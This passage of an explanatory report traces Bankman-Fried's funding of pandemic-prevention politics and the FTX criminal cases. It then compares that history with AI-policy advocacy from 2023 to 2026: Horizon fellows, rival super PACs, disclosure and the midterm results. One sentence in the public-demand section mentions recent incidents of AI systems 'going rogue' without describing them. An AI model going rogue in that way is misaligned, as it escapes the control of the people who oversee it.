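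The two motives overlapped when Bankman-Fried co-hosted a fundraiser for Representative Ritchie Torres of New York. Levine told The Intercept that Torres had pushed for prototype vaccines and protective equipment. Torres was also one of crypto's most outspoken supporters in Congress. The Intercept disclosed that in September 2022 it received $500,000 from Bankman-Fried's family foundation for coverage of pandemic prevention.

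The most damaging evidence appeared in 2023, when Salame pleaded guilty to campaign finance crimes. Prosecutors quoted a private message from November 2021 in which he said Bankman-Fried aimed to support pro-crypto politicians in both parties and get anti-crypto ones out of office. This was one employee's account of his boss's plans, but he had no reason to invent it at the time. The interest in pandemics looks real in GAP's work and in Flynn's race, but it was a cover for much of the Republican spending. Outsiders could not tell which dollars served which purpose, and honest recipients of the pandemic money were held responsible for both.

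### The collapse and the criminal cases

In May 2022 Bankman-Fried said on a podcast that he might spend $1 billion on the 2024 elections. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from GAP that month.

In December 2022 federal prosecutors charged Sam Bankman-Fried with fraud and with conspiring to break campaign finance law. They dropped the campaign finance charge in July 2023 because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it, but at trial they presented the donations as one of the ways he had used customers' money. The jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

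His colleagues' guilty pleas establish more about the political money. Salame admitted to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and was sentenced to seven and a half years in prison. He had donated in his own name, using money from Alameda that the company's books recorded as loans. American Dream Federal Action properly disclosed him as its donor, but that disclosure probably hid whose money it was. Singh, who gave mainly to Democrats, pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy and other crimes. He cooperated with prosecutors and served no prison time.

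FTX's new managers made two allegations about GAP in the bankruptcy court. The first was that Sam had directed $35 million or more to the group. They made it in a suit against Sam, Singh, Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, The Block reported, so any judgment would have been against those four. The same complaint alleged that FTX executives had made over $100 million in political donations, mostly with money that had been mixed with customers' deposits. Sam's conviction supports the general charge that he misused customers' money, but it doesn't establish how much of that money reached GAP.

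The second claim concerned a four-bedroom townhouse on Capitol Hill that GAP owned and had put up for sale. FTX's managers said they believed GAP had bought the $3.3 million property with misappropriated customer funds. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Property Linked to FTX Customer Funds Pulled From Market*, GAP took the house off the market after a reporter called the estate agent, who described the withdrawal as a show of good faith. It is unclear how either claim ended.

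Prosecutors did not charge Gabe in any of these cases. He ran GAP and also took part in the election work, for instance by co-hosting a fundraiser for Alex Bores, a candidate for the New York State Assembly, but none of this shows that he knew where the money came from. The estate's lawyers also tried to connect him to a memo about buying the Pacific island state of Nauru as a refuge for effective altruists in a catastrophe. His spokesperson replied that he had only received a link to the memo by email and had neither written nor requested it. The Block later corrected its story to clarify that he was not the author.

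### When a cause has one donor

The fraud makes this case unusual, but depending on one donor is risky even if he is honest. If he loses his fortune or his interest, the cause loses its funding overnight. His business interests also become a problem for the cause, as Flynn discovered. Nobody can overrule him, whereas a membership organisation would have had to persuade a board or its members before spending $11 million on one primary, and somebody might have asked whether attacking the likely winner was wise. GAP's readers asked in 2021 who could veto a bad idea, and they never got a clear answer.

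The best reply is that pandemic prevention had no members to consult. The people who would benefit most are future victims, who don't know who they are and don't form lobbies. At first, such a cause may get a rich patron or nobody. It also competes for attention with industries that have plenty of money and no scruples about spending it. If Sam had waited for a broad base of donors, GAP could not have hired its lobbyists in time for the 2021 budget bill.

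This is a good argument for accepting a patron's money to get started, but a weaker one for letting him choose the candidates. GAP could have taken Sam's money for lobbying while asking him not to intervene in primaries in the name of pandemic prevention, and it could have used its early years to find other funders. If he had refused, GAP would have had to decide whether it could do without him. In Oregon, the money bought name recognition for a candidate whom few people in the district had asked for, and voters who noticed where it came from had good reason to wonder what the donor wanted.

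## What was learned for advocacy on AI (2023–2026)

### The fellows Open Philanthropy paid for

FTX failed a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so effective altruists had only one large funder left, Open Philanthropy, when Washington began to take a serious interest in AI. Among other things, Open Philanthropy paid for expertise by funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks to work on AI policy.

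In October 2023 Politico reported on more than a dozen of these fellows. Fortune (2023) said the story described an organisation with billionaire backers and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic "covertly" wielding influence across Washington. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to AI's long-term risks at the expense of other problems. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, said Open Philanthropy was pushing for a licensing system that only a few well-funded companies could satisfy, and that those companies belonged to the funder's own network. The New American, a conservative magazine, repeated her charge.

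A spokesman replied that Open Philanthropy was separate from Horizon and denied that it had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He said Horizon's founders had at first run the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they could set up their own legal entity and pay the salaries themselves. Supporters point to the programme's results. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who finished has stayed in policy or public service.

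That record shows that the fellows wanted careers in government, but not that their advice was balanced. Open Philanthropy could also influence the programme without taking part in hiring, because Horizon's staff knew what their funder cared about. The word "covertly" seems unfair, though, since Horizon publishes a list of its fellows. A congressional office without a technical specialist might otherwise have relied on the companies' lobbyists.

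### Super PACs on both sides

Far more money arrived in August 2025, when technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation. Supporters of stricter rules answered with a network named Public First. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned mainly against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, traced their donors and results:

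| Group | Main known funders | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, to an affiliated nonprofit); its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers | Binding safety rules for leading AI companies | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
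| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; teachers' and professors' unions | Make AI-industry money a political liability | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | The same | All six of its targets lost |

Gage put the super PACs' total spending at $72.3 million. Safety advocates and their allies, who wanted stricter rules, spent $44.4 million of it, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million.

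Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a much larger figure, over $180 million. It counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits before the election, whether or not those groups had spent it. It also combines the money from OpenAI's side and Anthropic's side, which funded opposing campaigns. The total is a fair measure of how much the industry's money could dominate the debate, but not of support for a single agenda.

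Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that this wave makes the effect of the money hard to isolate. The two smaller groups' perfect record is also less impressive than it looks. Their eleven victories involved only ten people, because both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. The wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat.

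Win rates can mislead even in a normal year. The spokesman for the crypto network Fairshake had boasted of backing winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

### More donors

Most commentators on these campaigns were writing about AI or crypto money, and the comparisons with GAP are this report's inferences from GAP's history, not the commentators' own arguments. The clearest comparison concerns the danger of relying on one donor. Founders Pledge makes a mild version of this point by telling donors that Horizon could use more money without displacing its existing funders.

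Leading the Future's donors broke no law, but its funding still proved fragile. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation, apparently his second, after OpenAI's staff protested. An aide said the investor Ron Conway regretted ever donating. The main committee then raised nothing in the third quarter of 2026, just before the election.

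Safety groups now have more donors than GAP did, which got perhaps three quarters of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried. Guardrails Alliance also has support from unions, whose members can vote out their leaders. But Public First depends heavily on Anthropic. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's personal gift, and Anthropic researchers have given too. These are separate donors, but their wealth probably depends on the same company. If Anthropic lost much of its value or changed its position on regulation, several of them might stop giving at once.

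An AI company is also a more awkward funder of advocacy for AI regulation than a foundation. Anthropic would have to obey the rules that Public First wants, which suggests that it is not simply buying leniency. But strict rules can suit a company that already has the staff to comply with them, which was Raji's objection in 2023. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its gift from being used on elections. That limits what the company can buy directly, though a group whose research and lobbying are already paid for can more easily raise money for elections.

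The best defence of taking Anthropic's money is that the other side launched with more than $100 million, and safety groups might have had little money to respond with if they had refused. GAP had few alternatives to Sam, but by 2026 safety groups could turn to unions, Democratic donors and employees of rival AI companies, so they had less excuse for letting one company become indispensable.

### Saying who pays

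Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules and better enforcement of the requirement that outside spending be independent of candidates. It also wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending.

Brockman's reversal is good evidence for the value of disclosure. OpenAI's employees could object because they knew what he was paying for, and coverage in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, reportedly helped prompt their objections. Nobody at FTX or GAP is known to have had a comparable effect on Sam.

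Voters may still learn very little from legal disclosure. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, the Democratic arm of Leading the Future, praised a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA". Another advertisement, in Texas, recommended a Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Viewers would need to look up the committee to learn that AI investors had paid for the advertisement. The names of Public First's arms, Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values, are no more informative.

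Naming donors gives opponents something to attack. After Anthropic announced its gift to Public First, its critics could describe the whole campaign for AI safety as a company project. But a group that names its donors can at least prepare an answer, which is better than having a reporter discover the donor after the vote, as happened with one of the groups that backed Carrick Flynn in Oregon.

### Working with both parties

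In 2021, a commenter warned GAP that avoiding partisanship takes effort from the start. Public First made that effort, with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Gage lists four Democrats it supported who won, including Scott Wiener in California, and four Republicans it supported who lost. The exception among the Republicans was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won. Gage concludes that supporting Republicans did not work this year.

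That judgement is about winning seats, not passing laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, in which case they would need four Republicans to end debate on a bill, as well as President Trump's signature. But Hashim thought a strong AI law had become much more likely, partly because the size of their defeat might embolden Republicans to defy Trump.

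Some Republicans have their own reasons to cooperate. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Sean Spicer, Trump's former press secretary, argued that the party should write Trump's AI accord into law to win back the issue by 2028. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, urged her party not to wait until 2028. She has also sponsored an AI bill with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Hashim expected Congress to pass something stronger than their bill early in 2027.

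GAP's defenders had argued in 2021 that a small lobby should court whichever party is writing the bill. Large Democratic majorities make that argument attractive again, since the party has less need to compromise. But Democrats disagree among themselves, and Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that pressure to deliver results would divide them. A group with allies in only one party would then have to pick a faction, and could lose its influence whenever Congress changed hands.

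A political group that raises money by presenting itself as bipartisan risks alienating some donors if it then makes partisan moves. Hashim and Irwin thought Leading the Future had recruited donors from both parties and then made this mistake, as Fairshake had before it.

### Public demand

GAP had struggled because voters were not asking for pandemic money, whereas AI campaigners in 2026 had public support. Voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and 56% told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. Hashim and Irwin concluded before the election that voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation and that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that".

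Analysts disagree about how many votes AI changed. Hashim thought it decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also said anger over data centres helped Democrats. The exit poll can't settle this, because loyal Democrats may call AI a major factor even if it didn't change their votes. The ballot measures are stronger evidence because people voted directly on data centres.

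Advocates probably did not create this demand, however. Sledge pointed to data centres and fear for jobs, and Hashim and Irwin to recent incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue. Some effective altruists had earlier complained that the movement's institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development, for fear of losing influence. If they were right, the movement benefited from public anger that it had been reluctant to encourage.

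Public anger about AI may also be more about data centres than about the risks of advanced models. In a Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Many of them may not care whether the government tests advanced models before release. COVID-19 was a far bigger shock than any AI incident so far, but it produced no lasting movement for pandemic prevention. A data centre is easier to organise against than the risk of a future disaster because it has an address and an owner, and is often subject to a local vote.

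Campaigners who cannot create public demand can still prepare for it. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised them to prepare for the period just after the midterms and to get legislation passed before the next primaries made agreement harder. GAP had hurried for a similar reason in 2021, but without the public pressure that AI campaigners now have.

### Picking candidates

After Flynn's defeat in 2022, one effective altruist argued that the movement should persuade people already in office rather than try to elect its own candidates. The Democratic primary for New York's 12th District tested that advice in 2026.

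Alex Bores, the state legislator for whom Gabe Bankman-Fried had once co-hosted a fundraiser, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

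Sledge put the two networks' spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in the primaries. Protect Our Future had likewise put almost half its money into one Oregon primary. In both races, the safety-minded side spent more than $10 million on a candidate who lost to a potential ally.

Leading the Future also gained little. The industry's $8 million went toward replacing one supporter of regulation with another, since Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Sledge found that both networks then became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

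Safety groups have two good reasons not to give up on elections. First, they can back experienced candidates. Bores and Wiener both had records as legislators, and Wiener won his seat with help from a super PAC that had received millions from Public First. Second, election spending affects politicians who never receive any. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress comes largely from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and Hashim expected members to fear the AI industry less after its losses. Safety groups may have gained more from showing that the industry could be beaten than from winning any seat.

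Even so, relying on fear is risky for a small movement, because the fear disappears after a few defeats. Lobbyists and expert staff can work with Lasher as easily as with Bores. Donor-funded expertise also attracts suspicion, as the 2023 controversy shows, but it makes fewer enemies than an attack advertisement.

### Bankman-Fried and the campaign against AI regulation

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to coerce the military. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hegseth's under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The administration opposed AI regulation because it feared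 losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI companies had lifted. About 70% of effective altruists lean left, which made the movement a convenient opponent.

Commentators soon brought up FTX. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, Strom (2026) argued that a "clan" with shared beliefs and financial interests was behind the campaign for AI safety. Strom reproduced a post in which an account named Innovation Council accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly" and said Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's $580 million funding round in 2022.

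Anthropic did take money from Bankman-Fried before FTX failed, and since he had used customers' money elsewhere, people may reasonably ask where this money came from. But buying shares in a company is different from directing it, and FTX's bankruptcy took its assets out of his control. The social connections are also real. Forlini notes that many effective altruists went to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could be both very useful and very dangerous. None of this shows that Amodei knew of the fraud or that safety groups take orders from Anthropic.

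The charge of regulatory monopoly would matter even if Bankman-Fried had never invested in Anthropic. Anthropic could gain from rules that smaller rivals find too expensive, and lawmakers should examine each proposal with that in mind, but Bankman-Fried's crimes don't help them do so. The people spreading the story may also have interests at stake. Irwin and colleagues reported that the directors of a similarly named group, Innovation Council Action, include executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who has helped to shape Trump's AI policy.

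Among other critics, Carroll (2026), in *Effective altruism*, described the movement as a wealthy, global "atheist religion" of the technology elite that now sought influence over AI. From the left, Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, began with FTX's collapse and argued that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced the philosophy because it justified hoarding wealth. Four years after FTX failed, writers with little else in common still used it to introduce the movement.

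The strongest reply is that worry about AI has spread far beyond effective altruists. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and observes that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the administration's campaign began. Even Strom grants that some of the fear is "organic". The poll makes it implausible that a small circle of donors caused the fear, though it doesn't prove that the fear is justified. By mid-October, Hashim and Irwin wrote, the government's new Super Intelligence Force had commissioned a report on AI risks and asked Michael, who had denounced effective altruism only weeks earlier, to set up a system for reporting AI incidents.
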